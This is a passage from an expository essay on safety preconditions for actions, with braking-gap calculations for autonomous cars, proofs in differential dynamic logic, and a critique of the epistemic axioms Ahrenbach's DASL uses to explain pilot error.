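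Much of the calculation uses two of Dijkstra's rules. For an assignment x := E, the weakest precondition is R with every x replaced by E. For a sequence, wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)), so one works backwards from the result. Dijkstra used the calculated preconditions as guards, which are tests that must be true for a statement to run. Suppose a program has to set m to the larger of x and y. The statement m := x gives the right result exactly when x ≥ y, so x ≥ y becomes its guard. The statement m := y gets the guard y ≥ x, and together the guards cover every case.

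Researchers in autonomous driving use the backward method for manoeuvres with several stages. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes it for a car that has to pull over. In each stage, the car must stay safe, reach the stage's goal and end in a state that satisfies the precondition of the next stage.

### Harm during the action and harm after it

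A weakest precondition concerns only the state in which the action ends, so it can miss a collision on the way. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s is behind one doing 20 m/s, and both brake at the same moment, the rear car at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². After 2.5 seconds, when both are doing 10 m/s, the rear car has gained 12.5 m on the front one, so the initial gap must be larger than that. The rear car needs 56.25 m to stop and the front car needs 50 m, so a check of their stopping positions alone requires a gap of only 6.25 m. It would accept a gap of 8 m, with which the cars would crash. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this flaw in the following-distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. One remedy is a logic that states the requirement on the final state separately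 from the requirement on the states along the way. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses statements with a precondition, a program, a result that holds at the end and a safety condition that holds throughout.

An action that does no harm while it is carried out can still make later harm unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

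Take a car doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Every half second its controller chooses between accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at 6 m/s². The harm to avoid is running into the obstacle, and a car that stops just as it touches the obstacle counts as safe. Accelerating for half a second covers

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

and leaves the car doing 21 m/s. To stop from that speed it needs another

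21² / (2 × 6) = 36.75 m

The safety precondition for accelerating is therefore a gap of at least 47 m. With a gap of 40 m, the car can accelerate for the half second and still be 29.75 m from the obstacle, but it will then hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can.

| Gap at 20 m/s | Accelerate for 0.5 s, then brake | Brake at once |
|---|---|---|
| 47 m or more | Stops in time | Stops in time |
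| 33.3 m to 47 m | No collision while accelerating, but one afterwards | Stops in time |
| 10.25 m to 33.3 m | No collision while accelerating, but one afterwards | Collision at a lower speed |
| Less than 10.25 m | Collision while accelerating | Collision at a lower speed |

With any gap between 10.25 m and 47 m, accelerating is executable and causes no collision while it lasts, but it is unsafe. Between 33.3 m and 47 m, accelerating makes an avoidable collision unavoidable. Below 33.3 m, the collision is already unavoidable, so pre_s is false for both actions and can't be used to choose between them. The choice still matters, because at 30 m a car that brakes at once hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, while one that accelerates first hits it at about 14 m/s. The controller therefore needs a ranking of bad outcomes as well as a safety precondition, as does the robot with fire on one side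 and contamination on the other.

### Controlled invariant sets

A controlled invariant set is a set of harmless states in which the agent always has at least one action certain to keep it in the set. An agent that starts there and keeps choosing such actions never comes to harm. The largest such set contains every state from which the agent can be sure of avoiding harm forever. In control theory, this largest set is called the viability kernel (*Safe Value Functions*, 2021).

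If I is this largest set, an action is safe in the states from which it is certain to end in I without doing harm on the way. For the car, I consists of the states in which the gap d is at least v²/2B, where v is the speed and B the braking rate, because from there the car can brake to a stop in time. Accelerating at rate A for a time T reduces d by vT + AT²/2 and raises v to v + AT. Dijkstra's assignment rule, applied to d ≥ v²/2B, then gives

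pre_s(accelerate): d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

which is 47 m for the numbers above. The car only moves forwards, so if it has not reached the obstacle by the end of the half second, it did not reach it earlier.

When a model has finitely many states, a program can find I by elimination. It starts with all the harmless states and deletes each one where an outside event could take the system out of the remaining set, or where no action is certain to keep it there, repeating this until no more states need to be deleted. In the airliner model, it starts with w1, w2 and w3. A fault at w3 would stall the aircraft, because the stick is already back, so the program deletes w3. It keeps the other two because the pilot can hold the stick neutral in both, and a fault at w1 leads only to w2. No pull is then safe, even at w1 with protection on, since it leads to w3. The more familiar condition, that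 a pull is safe while protection is on, holds only if the modeller assumes that protection never fails while the stick is back.

### Proofs about continuous motion

Elimination does not work directly for a car, whose position and speed can take infinitely many values. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic extends dynamic logic to such systems by allowing differential equations inside programs. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) sets out the notation, which includes these constructs:

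- x := e gives x the value of e.
- ?P lets the run continue only if P is true.
- x′ = f(x) & Q lets x change according to the differential equation, for any length of time, as long as Q stays true.
- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs one of the two, and α∗ repeats α any number of times.

The formula [α]P still means that P is true after every run of α. A run may end at any moment of the car's motion, so a proof of [α]P shows that P is true throughout the motion.

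Safety theorems in this logic usually have the form

starting condition → [(control; motion)∗] no harm

Platzer, in *Logic of Autonomous Dynamical Systems*, gives the theorem for a car at position x that must not pass a traffic light at m. It can accelerate at A or brake at b, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions:

A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → [(control; motion)∗] x ≤ m

Here *control* is the choice (?Q; a := A) ∪ (a := −b). During *motion*, x changes at rate v and v changes at rate a for up to ε seconds, and the speed v never becomes negative.

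If the car can stop before the light at the start, it will never pass the light, however many decisions it makes and whichever allowed action it chooses each time. Braking is always allowed, but accelerating is allowed only when the guard Q is true:

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

This is the gap formula rearranged. With the same numbers, it requires 12(m − x) ≥ 564, or a gap of at least 47 m.

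The proof uses the condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x) as an invariant, meaning that it stays true from one decision to the next. It is true at the start by assumption, and it implies x ≤ m because v² cannot be negative. Neither action can make it false. While the car brakes, both sides of the inequality fall at the same rate, 2bv, so it still holds. If the car accelerates, Q guarantees that the inequality will hold when the next decision is due. The logic's axioms turn each step into a statement about real numbers that a computer can decide. When a differential equation has no convenient solution, the prover can often use rates of change alone, as in the braking step.

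*KeYmaera*, a theorem prover for this logic, has handled much harder cases. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) lists proofs about highway lane controllers, cars at intersections, variable speed limits and left-turn assistants.

In these proofs, a person has to supply the invariant and the guards. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates that step. An engineer describes the actions, the motion and the harm, leaves blanks for the conditions, and the program fills them in. The main example is a train that must stop before the end of its assigned stretch of track. Because a plan may involve any number of decisions, the program first looks for states that are safe if the controller chooses one action and keeps to it for ever. For the train that action is braking, and the program can prove that considering only braking misses no state from which the train can be kept safe,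 because accelerating never helps a train to stop.

For other systems, a single action is not enough. Kabra and colleagues consider a robot that cannot stop and has to go left along one corridor and then down another. If it may never change direction, only the second corridor is safe. If it may turn once, the first corridor is also safe, except for the dead end beyond the turning. This holds only if the robot is too slow to cross the corridor's full width between two decisions, because a faster robot could miss its chance to turn.

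### Uncertain brakes and slippery roads

The 47 m figure relies on the car braking at exactly 6 m/s². If the braking rate can vary within a range, the car must be able to stop at every rate in it, so the formula uses the lowest. Grip often sets that lowest rate. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces B with the smaller of the brakes' mechanical limit and μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². With the paper's friction values and the same car, the safety precondition for accelerating changes as follows.

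| Road | μ | Braking rate | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 6.0 m/s² (limit of the brakes) | 47 m |
| Wet | 0.4 | 3.9 m/s² | 66 m |
| Snow | 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 123 m |

The required gap also depends on the road's slope. *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) subtracts the worst-case effect of gravity and other disturbances from a vehicle's guaranteed braking rate. On a snowy road with a 10% downhill gradient, this halves the rate and raises the gap to about 234 m. At a gradient of around 20%, gravity cancels the braking, so no gap is large enough.

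Koopman and colleagues point out that a car that always assumed it was on an icy hill would be safe, but hardly anyone would want it. They propose dividing driving conditions into narrow classes and proving a safe distance within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right class. Yang and colleagues built a system in which an AI model picks the class from camera images, labelling the road as dry, wet or snowy every two seconds. They tested the system in simulation behind a car that brakes hard to a stop. On snow, the controller succeeded in all of its runs with adjusted limits, but in only half with the limits fixed at dry-road values. The image model labelled the road surface correctly in 99.4% of test images, but these came from the same simulator as its training images. If it mistook snow for a dry road, the controller would accept a gap of 47 m where it needed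 123 m, and the proof would no longer guarantee safety.

Uncertainty also creates states in which no plan guarantees safety but harm is not certain. If the car's brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², it needs between 33.3 and 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so with a gap of 40 m it may or may not collide. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, therefore distinguish unsafe states, where no plan guarantees safety, from failed ones, where harm has happened or is certain. They divide the remaining states into "critical" ones, where a safe plan must begin at once, and "safeable" ones, where it can wait until the next decision. They apply the scheme to aircraft, including as a safety controller for the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Other researchers have compared ACAS X's advice with derived safe regions.

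### What the derivation presupposes

A theorem that assumes a car brakes at 6 m/s² applies only to cars that do. Real braking distance may also depend on more than the car's current speed. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined two autopilots, Apollo and Autoware, and found that both needed much more distance to stop from 27.5 m/s if they started braking at that speed than if they were already braking from 30 m/s. The difference was 26.0 m for Apollo and 22.1 m for Autoware. A formula that contains only speed and gap therefore cannot be exact for either autopilot.

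A flawed model can also let a prover certify an unsafe controller. Suppose someone adds x ≤ m to the condition on the car's motion because cars do not drive through walls. The model then excludes every run that would end in a crash, so the prover will certify a controller that only accelerates. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) develops checks for modelling flaws that let faulty controllers pass. Such checks cannot establish that the brakes are as good as the model assumes. Cosner (2025), in *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty*, warns that guarantees based on a perfectly known model and state can create false confidence, since those assumptions rarely hold outside the laboratory.

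**The harm.** The gap formula only rules out hitting the obstacle. In the simulated snow runs, the controller with fixed limits rarely got too close to the car in front, but it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and slid out of its lane. A condition on the gap alone would not count that as harm. The exact wording of the condition also matters. Kabra and colleagues forbid the train to reach the end of its track, whereas Platzer's car may reach the light but not pass it, so a gap of exactly 47 m is unsafe under the train's condition and safe under the car's. If the designer also wants to spare passengers an emergency stop, the formula needs a lower braking rate. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives 4 m/s² as an example of comfortable braking, and at that rate the required gap rises to 65 m.

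The required gap depends on the time horizon. If the car only has to avoid a collision during the half second of acceleration, any gap above 10.25 m is enough. If it must be able to avoid a collision for two seconds, the gap must exceed 35 m. The car has stopped after four seconds, so a longer horizon does not raise the required gap above 47 m. Some methods, such as the one in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), calculate the safe set for a chosen horizon. Choosing a horizon is harder for an aircraft because it cannot stop in mid-air. In the aircraft plans of Kouskoulas and colleagues, the last action continues forever, so the proof has to cover unlimited time.

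**Other agents.** So far the obstacle has stood still. Suppose instead that it is a car also travelling at 20 m/s, which can brake at no more than 8 m/s². It will travel at least 25 m before it stops, so the RSS formula subtracts 25 m, and the car behind may accelerate with a gap of only 22 m. If better brakes and tyres let the car in front brake at 10 m/s², the gap has to be 27 m. Some assumption about other drivers is unavoidable, because a car surrounded by others cannot avoid a collision if they all close in on it. Hasuo describes the assumptions in RSS as contracts, under which each driver follows certain rules, such as not cutting in recklessly, and may rely on the others to do the same. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) treats the environment as an opponent in a game. An action is allowed only if the controller can still win whatever the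 opponent does, and each assumption about other drivers becomes a limit on the opponent's moves.

### Conditions from a manual and derived conditions

Ahrenbach's condition for a hard nose-up command (normal mode and consistent airspeed readings) omits stalls, how long the aircraft has to stay safe, and whether protection might fail halfway through the pull. The people who write such conditions may have considered all of this, but a reader cannot recover their reasoning from the condition alone. A derived condition comes with its assumptions. Someone with only "keep 47 m" in a manual would not know what to do on a wet road, but an engineer who has the derivation and doubts its figure of 6 m/s² can change it and recalculate the gap.

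One advantage of the manual is that it can include a danger that test pilots discovered but nobody has managed to model. Another is that a pilot can check its conditions on the instruments, whereas no dashboard displays the grip of the road a hundred metres ahead. When an agent cannot check a derived condition, it has to use a stricter one that it can check, such as the 123 m for snow whenever the surface is in doubt.

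Where both kinds of condition exist, comparing them can expose hidden assumptions. German traffic law requires a driver to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) turns this rule into a formula in which the driver behind keeps a constant speed until reacting. With both cars at 20 m/s, the same brakes as before and a reaction time of half a second, the formula gives a minimum distance of 18.3 m. The derived condition for accelerating requires 22 m, so a driver 20 m behind the other car satisfies the formula but cannot safely accelerate. Both figures are correct, but they differ because the legal rule sets one distance for following a car, while a safety precondition is specific to an action, and accelerating needs more room than holding a steady speed.

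## Acting only when one believes the action is safe

Whether a safety precondition holds depends on the state of the aircraft or the road, but pilots and drivers act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. Ahrenbach infers a pilot's beliefs from the pilot's inputs, much as a listener can infer from a question that the speaker doesn't know the answer. If a pilot pulls hard on the stick when that is unsafe, an observer can also infer what the pilot is unaware of.

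### From an unsafe action to missing knowledge

The argument uses axioms T and D and three further principles:

- PR: does(a) ⇒ B pre_s(a). An agent performs an action only if it believes that the action's safety precondition holds.
- EP1: Kφ ⇒ Bφ. Whatever an agent knows, it believes.
- EP2: Bφ ⇒ BKφ. Whatever an agent believes, it believes that it knows.

Ahrenbach calls a pilot who acts this way minimally rational. The version of PR given here is the one required for the argument. It differs from the formula in Ahrenbach's own list of axioms and avoids faults in that formula.

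Suppose that an agent performs a while pre_s(a) is false.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | does(a) | The agent performs a |
| 2 | ¬pre_s(a) | The action is unsafe |
| 3 | B pre_s(a) | Line 1 and PR |
| 4 | ¬K pre_s(a) | Line 2 and T: nobody knows a falsehood |
| 5 | BK pre_s(a) | Line 3 and EP2 |
| 6 | ¬B¬K pre_s(a) | Line 5 and D: nobody believes both a formula and its negation |
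| 7 | ¬K¬K pre_s(a) | Line 6 and EP1 |

Line 7 holds because if the agent knew that it does not know pre_s(a), then by EP1 it would also believe this, which line 6 rules out. So the agent does not know that the action is safe (line 4), and does not know that it lacks this knowledge (line 7). Ahrenbach describes this combination as a lack of negative introspection.

The pilot who read the display at w1 and then missed the fault is an example. At w2 this pilot still believes the aircraft is in w1, so the belief arrows from both worlds lead to w1. The pilot pulls. Line 3 is true because pre_s(pull) holds at w1, and line 4 because it fails at w2. Line 5 is true because at w1 the pilot has just read the display and knows that protection is on. Line 7 is true because at w2 the pilot cannot rule out w1, where they would know that protection is on. All the axioms hold in this model, so the premises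 are at least consistent.

When a safety precondition has several parts, the argument also shows which part the agent is missing. An agent who believes a conjunction believes each part, so lines 3 to 7 also apply to any single part that is false. For the pull at w2, the false part is "protection is on", since the stick is neutral.

DASL has one more principle of this kind, EP3 (Bφ ⇒ KBφ), which means that agents know what they believe. The derivation does not need it, and Ahrenbach's version for the proof assistant Coq does not list it among the axioms.

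### Two properties for a cockpit to guarantee

Ahrenbach turns the conclusion into a design requirement by defining two properties that a cockpit should maintain.

- Safety Negative Introspection (SNI): ¬pre_s(a) ⇒ K¬K pre_s(a). If the safety precondition is false, the agent knows that it does not know it to be true.
- Unsafety Delivery (UD): ¬pre_s(a) ⇒ K¬pre_s(a). If the safety precondition is false, the agent knows that it is false.

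In the airliner, a warning that reads "protection off" provides UD if the pilot reads and understands it. A display that merely goes blank when protection fails can provide SNI, since a pilot who notices the blank display knows that the protection status is unknown.

UD implies SNI. Axiom T states that Kφ ⇒ φ, so ¬φ ⇒ ¬Kφ. Agents in DASL know all theorems, including this one, which gives K(¬φ ⇒ ¬Kφ). An agent who knows an implication and its antecedent also knows its consequent, so K¬φ ⇒ K¬Kφ. When φ is pre_s(a), this means that an agent who knows that the safety precondition is false also knows that it does not know the precondition to be true. Ahrenbach's proof is longer. It infers KB¬φ from B¬φ and justifies this step by general properties of knowledge, but the step needs EP3. The proof above needs only T and those general properties.

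The converse fails, as a model with two worlds shows. (Ahrenbach mentions three worlds but lists two.) Let φ be false at u and true at v, and let knowledge arrows run from each world to itself and to the other. Kφ is false at both worlds, because each has an arrow to u. So K¬Kφ is true at u, as SNI requires. But K¬φ is false at u, because the agent cannot rule out v, so UD fails. A pilot at w2 who watches only the attitude indicator is in this situation, with w2 as u and w1 as v. To satisfy EP2, the belief arrows must also lead to both worlds, so the pilot has no belief either way about protection.

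By PR, a pilot pulls only if they believe the pull is safe, so SNI is already enough to prevent the unsafe action if the premises hold. This depends on EP2, because without it a pilot could know that the status is unknown, assume that protection is on anyway, and pull. In practice, whether a blank display is enough or the cockpit has to announce that protection is off depends on EP2.

UD fails even without EP2. From B pre_s(a), axiom D gives ¬B¬pre_s(a), and EP1 then gives ¬K¬pre_s(a), so someone who performs an unsafe action does not know that it is unsafe. Ahrenbach reaches this result through the failure of SNI and calls it the stronger conclusion, but it is the weaker one. The formula ¬K¬Kφ implies ¬K¬φ, but the converse fails because an agent can know that it does not know φ without knowing that φ is false.

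### Ignorance of the date

DASL grew out of a static logic called Agent Safety Logic, which had operators for knowledge, belief and safety but could not describe how actions change the world. The thesis *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic* applied it to a common class of pilot errors, and Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe then developed it in an article. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) criticized the logic and rebuilt it in the verification system PVS in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a Honeywell and SRI International report for NASA.

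The static logic has an operator S(P, Q), where Q stands for an action and P for the condition under which it is safe. S(P, Q) implies P. The axiom corresponding to PR is

Q ⇒ B S(P, Q)

With EP2, it follows that Q ⇒ BKP, that is, if the pilot does Q, they believe that they know P. But the axioms don't connect P to Q, or even identify Q as an action. In one test case, Q was a steep left bank and P was "all artificial horizons indicate a steep right bank". Alves and colleagues point out that P could just as well have been "today is Christmas Day". On any other date, the same proof would have led to the conclusion that the crash happened because the pilot was unaware of not knowing that it was Christmas.

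The PVS version has another flaw, which Alves and colleagues do not mention. Applying the axiom to both P and its negation implies that a pilot who does Q believes both, which axiom D forbids. Q can be any formula, including one that is true everywhere, so the axioms contradict each other and PVS could prove anything from them. Ahrenbach and Goodloe had described how to obtain P from a flight safety manual, but Alves and colleagues left that out because the axioms did not use it.

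DASL builds the connection into the logic by naming actions and using pre_s to assign each one a single formula. An unsafe pull therefore implies a belief about pre_s(pull) and its logical consequences, not about an arbitrary P. In the Coq version, that formula must consist of a flight mode and left, middle and right instrument readings, so it cannot include the date.

The general logic still lets a modeller define pre_s(pull) as "today is Christmas Day", though a colleague could see the error in the definition and object to it. Calculating pre_s from the action's effects prevents this error, because the date doesn't affect the result of a pull.

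### Believing that one knows

Alves and colleagues object most to the premise EP2. They see little point in saying that a pilot believes they know something when one could say that the pilot believes it. Very little in an aircraft is certain enough for a pilot to know it. They also note that EP2 reverses a more usual principle, BKφ ⇒ Bφ, which DASL can derive from T. The usual principle is harmless, since anyone who believes that they know φ should also believe φ, but EP2 is a substantial addition.

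The pilot who takes protection for granted without ever looking at a display is a counterexample. This pilot believes that protection is on but does not know it even at w1, the only world their belief arrows lead to, so they do not believe that they know it. Many people similarly assume that the brakes of a hired car work, and would readily admit that they have not checked. If such a pilot pulls at w2, the action is unsafe and rests on a false belief, but line 7 is false because the pilot knows that they do not know that protection is on.

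Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, defends EP2 by taking "belief" to mean subjective certainty. People who are certain of something take themselves to know it, and "I am certain that protection is on, but I don't know whether it is" sounds like a retraction. On this reading, the driver of the hired car assumes that the brakes work but does not believe it. Stalnaker also gives the core of the argument from line 3 to line 7. Someone who believes something false does not know it, but could not know that they do not know it without having inconsistent beliefs.

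It is less clear whether the certainty reading suits DASL. In *Knowledge, belief, normality, and introspection*, Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018) studied Stalnaker's system without axiom 4 for knowledge, the axiom that whoever knows φ knows that they know it. They concluded that the resulting notion of belief is too weak to count as certainty. DASL also omits this axiom. Repeated use of EP2 shows that a pilot who believes φ also believes that they know it, that they know that they know it, and so on without end. Oddly, DASL does not guarantee this unlimited self-knowledge even to a pilot who does know φ.

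The same study proves that in Stalnaker's system, with or without axiom 4, Bφ is equivalent to ¬K¬Kφ. The proof uses an axiom missing from Ahrenbach's list, that an agent who does not believe φ knows that it does not believe φ. This axiom follows from EP3 and the axioms for belief, so the equivalence also holds in DASL. Line 7 is therefore equivalent to line 3, and SNI fails for an unsafe action exactly when the agent believes the action is safe.

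*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) offers another explanation of why principles like EP2 seem plausible. It argues that they rely on two notions, knowledge based on evidence one already has and the weaker notion of what one could come to know. A pilot who believes that protection is on may believe only that a glance at the display would confirm it. If EP2 means no more than that, the argument shows only that the pilot does not know that a check would fail to confirm the belief, not that the pilot is unaware of not having checked.

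### Why knowledge lacks axiom 5

Alves and colleagues also find it contrived that Ahrenbach omits axiom 5 (¬Kφ ⇒ K¬Kφ) and then attributes accidents to a lack of negative introspection, the very thing the axiom would guarantee. They show what happens if one puts it back. Lines 3 to 7 establish Bφ ⇒ ¬K¬Kφ for any φ. Axiom 5 is equivalent to ¬K¬Kφ ⇒ Kφ, and together these give

Bφ ⇒ Kφ

With EP1, belief and knowledge then coincide, and by axiom T every belief is true. No pilot could wrongly believe that protection is on.

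Alves and colleagues blame EP2 for this result. *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* discusses the same collapse, which affects any logic that combines S5 for knowledge, KD45 for belief, EP1 and EP2. It argues that one can plausibly blame EP1, usually the least controversial of these assumptions. Stalnaker keeps both principles and rejects axiom 5, as Ahrenbach does. Anyone who accepts EP1 and EP2 and wants to describe mistaken agents has to reject axiom 5, so omitting it is less arbitrary than it looks. But the strength of this defence depends on the case for EP2.

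A weaker axiom, called 4.4, requires negative introspection only about true propositions:

φ ⇒ (¬Kφ ⇒ K¬Kφ)

Alves and colleagues suggest that 4.4 might preserve Ahrenbach's result and seem less contrived, but they did not examine it. It does preserve the result. When an action is unsafe, pre_s(a) is false, so 4.4 does not apply to it and line 7 stands. The model of the pilot who missed the fault satisfies 4.4 along with the other axioms. However, 4.4 also turns every true belief into knowledge. If φ is true and the agent believes it, lines 3 to 7 give ¬K¬Kφ, and 4.4 then gives Kφ. A pilot who guessed with complete confidence that protection was on, and happened to be right, would therefore know it. Stalnaker's system avoids this, and *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives a three-world model of it in which someone has a true belief without knowledge. The difference matters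 in a cockpit because a pilot who relies on a confident guess will be wrong when the next fault occurs.

### Knowledge without belief

Most philosophers accept EP1. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Knowing That P without Believing That P*, object that its defenders rarely argue for it, and think that in some cases a person plausibly knows something without determinately believing it. A pilot acting from habit might be such a case. Suppose the pilot has read the message that protection is off and could repeat it if asked, but under stress pulls as though protection were on. If we say this pilot knows that protection is off but does not believe it, EP1 fails, and so does the conclusion that someone who performs an unsafe action does not know that it is unsafe. In that case, repeating the message would not help.

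EP1 is also less plausible if belief means certainty, as Stalnaker's defence of EP2 requires, because it then implies that people know only what they are certain of. *Knowledge and Certainty* (Stanley 2008) defines subjective certainty as the highest degree of confidence and notes that sceptics have used the thesis that knowledge requires certainty to argue against knowledge. A pilot who has just read a reliable display surely knows what it showed, even with slight doubt about the wiring.

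EP1 is most plausible for a modest kind of belief and EP2 for a very strong kind. PR also suits the modest kind, since people constantly act on things they think are true without being certain. The full argument needs one kind of belief that fits all three. The shorter argument, that an agent who performs an unsafe action does not know that it is unsafe, uses only PR, D and EP1, so it works with modest belief. I would rely on the shorter argument in designing a cockpit, even though it shows less about the pilot's awareness of their own ignorance.

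### Three faults in the printed axiom

In Ahrenbach's list of axioms, PR is the formula

⟨a⟩φ ⇒ B⟨a,S⟩φ

for every φ. When φ is ⊤, it becomes ⟨a⟩⊤ ⇒ B⟨a,S⟩⊤. Since ⟨a,S⟩⊤ implies pre_s(a), the agent believes pre_s(a), as the derivation requires. But the formula has three faults. Neither Ahrenbach nor Alves and colleagues discuss them. The analysis of them here is original, and a reader can check it against DASL's definitions.

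Ahrenbach reads ⟨a⟩⊤ as meaning that the action's precondition holds and that the agent executes the action, but by DASL's definitions it means only that the precondition holds. The printed axiom therefore implies that anyone who can do action a believes that a is safe. At w2 the stick is neutral, so by the axiom every pilot there believes that a pull is safe, even one who has read the warning and is deliberately keeping still.

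The problem is worse when several actions are available. Suppose another aircraft is approaching at a slightly different height. Climbing is safe only if the other aircraft is below, and descending only if it is above. A pilot who can do either must believe that it is both below and above, which axiom D forbids. So DASL has no model in which both manoeuvres are possible.

Ahrenbach also derives K¬pre_s(a) ⇒ ¬⟨a⟩⊤ and explains it as the claim that a minimally rational pilot with the relevant knowledge "does not execute a bad action". But the formula implies that the pilot cannot execute it. In the airliner model, ⟨pull⟩⊤ is true exactly when the stick is neutral, so if a pilot learned at w2 that protection was off, the stick would already have to be back. For informed agents, this is the same as making pre_s part of pre, so no action is both unsafe and executable.

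The formula φ can describe anything that is true after the action, so the printed axiom requires the pilot to believe that they can safely bring about every result of the action. A pull at w2 ends in a stall, so ⟨pull⟩stalled is true there, and the axiom gives B⟨pull,S⟩stalled. This means the pilot must believe that they can pull safely and end up in a stall. No safe pull has that result, since the only one starts at w1 and leads to w3. Axiom D rules out believing something impossible, so the printed axiom is false at w2 whatever the pilot believes. DASL was meant to explain states like w2.

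This happens whenever pre_s correctly excludes harmful executions. Suppose a modeller derives pre_s(a) so that safe executions never lead to a certain harm. Then [a,S]¬harm is true in every state, and agents believe it because it is a theorem of the model. If ⟨a⟩harm were true in some state, the agent there would also believe that a safe execution leads to harm, and its beliefs would be inconsistent. So ⟨a⟩harm is true in no state. The more harms pre_s excludes, the more accidents the printed axiom rules out, though only in the model.

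**An inclusion in the wrong direction.** Ahrenbach's soundness theorem is supposed to show that PR is true in all models that meet certain conditions. For PR the condition is

(⟦a,S⟧ ∘ R_b) ⊆ ⟦a⟧

where R_b is the set of belief arrows. It says that if a belief arrow runs from w to v, and a safe execution of a at v leads to x, then executing a at w also leads to x. The proof assumes that φ holds after every safe execution at v and concludes that φ holds after every execution at w. But the condition only places the results at v among the results at w. There may be other results at w, and nothing guarantees φ for those. What the condition does support is [a]φ ⇒ B[a,S]φ: if a is certain to bring about φ, the agent believes that doing a safely would too. This can be true of an agent who believes that no safe execution is available.

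Reversing the inclusion makes the proof work but leaves almost no models. Pulls at w1 and w2 lead to different worlds, (w1, pull) and (w2, pull). In general, a result at w can be a result at v only if v is w, so an agent with any available action would have to believe that only the actual world is possible. This rules out the pilot at w2 who thinks they are in w1. Taken literally, the printed condition also rules out this pilot, because the safe pull at w1 leads to a world that no pull at w2 can reach.

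### How far does(a) repairs them

Replacing the printed axiom with does(a) ⇒ B pre_s(a) removes all three faults. A pilot now has to believe that pulling the stick is safe only if he pulls it, so a pilot who doesn't pull can believe that pulling is unsafe. The pilot who pulls has to believe pre_s(a) and its consequences, but not every fact about the outcome. The condition for soundness is also simple, since it requires only that if an agent performs a at w, pre_s(a) is true at every world that the belief arrows from w lead to. By the definition of B, this is exactly what the axiom requires.

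The result about informed agents becomes K¬pre_s(a) ⇒ ¬does(a). By EP1, an agent who knows that a is unsafe also believes that it is unsafe. By D, the agent then does not believe that a is safe, so by PR it does not perform a. The action can still be executable, in which case ⟨a⟩⊤ is true.

The repair also correctly describes what an observer can infer. Because the repaired PR is an axiom, every agent knows it. A copilot who knows that the pilot is pulling therefore knows that the pilot believes the pull is safe. To infer that the pilot is missing something, the copilot must also know that the pull is unsafe. Two pilots who share a mistake will see nothing odd in each other's inputs, but a flight computer that registers the fault can infer that the pilot is missing something.

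This requires extending the language of DASL, which has no expression does(a). A modeller has to add one for each agent and action, with the axiom does(a) ⇒ ⟨a⟩⊤, and state when it becomes true and when it stops being true. This is extra work, but no harder than stating an action's other effects, which the modeller already has to do because DASL's definition of post is circular.

One remaining problem is that people do not always know which action they are performing. The captain of Copa flight 201 is thought to have flipped a switch that did something other than what he intended. A person who makes such a mistake believes that the intended action is safe, not that the performed one is. A more cautious axiom would require the agent both to do *a* and to believe that it is doing *a*. Another problem is that a startled pilot may pull by reflex, with no belief about safety.

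A driver who accelerates with a gap of 40 m believes something like "I can still stop in time", not that the gap is at least 47 m, a number the driver has probably never thought about. The driver's belief is equivalent to the formula only for someone who knows the car's speed, acceleration and braking rate. An observer can reasonably conclude that the driver thinks the move is safe, but needs further evidence to say whether the driver has misjudged the distance, the speed or the brakes.

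### People who take known risks

The repaired PR still implies that nobody knowingly does anything unsafe, which is false of people in general. Some drivers exceed the speed limit to save ten minutes and would admit that it is dangerous. Firefighters enter buildings that may collapse. An observer who applied PR to these people would wrongly infer that they believe their actions are safe.

One reply is that "safe" should mean safe all things considered. A pilot who pulls hard without stall protection to clear a mountain may believe that every alternative is worse, and on this reading the pull counts as safe. Emergencies require something like this reading. When the car is already too close to the obstacle to stop, neither braking nor accelerating is safe. A driver who understands this and brakes is acting as sensibly as anyone could, but violates PR, which implies that an informed driver would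 do neither.

Under the comparative reading, braking in that car would count as safe even though it ends in a collision, so pre_s would no longer be the condition for avoiding harm. The reading also does not help with the speeding driver, who does not think that speeding is the safest option.

A milder difficulty is that PR rules out ordinary prudent risks if belief means certainty. A driver who overtakes when 99.9% confident that the road ahead is clear does not believe, in this sense, that overtaking is safe, and so violates PR without being reckless. The modeller can avoid this by writing a tolerable level of risk into pre_s, so that the driver is certain that the risk is small. Whether an action is safe then depends on how risky it is, not on whether an accident follows.

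PR therefore fails as a law of human behaviour, but it can serve as an assumption about a particular person in a particular situation. To make the assumption explicit, one can weaken the axiom:

does(a) ⇒ B pre_s(a) ∨ accepts(a)

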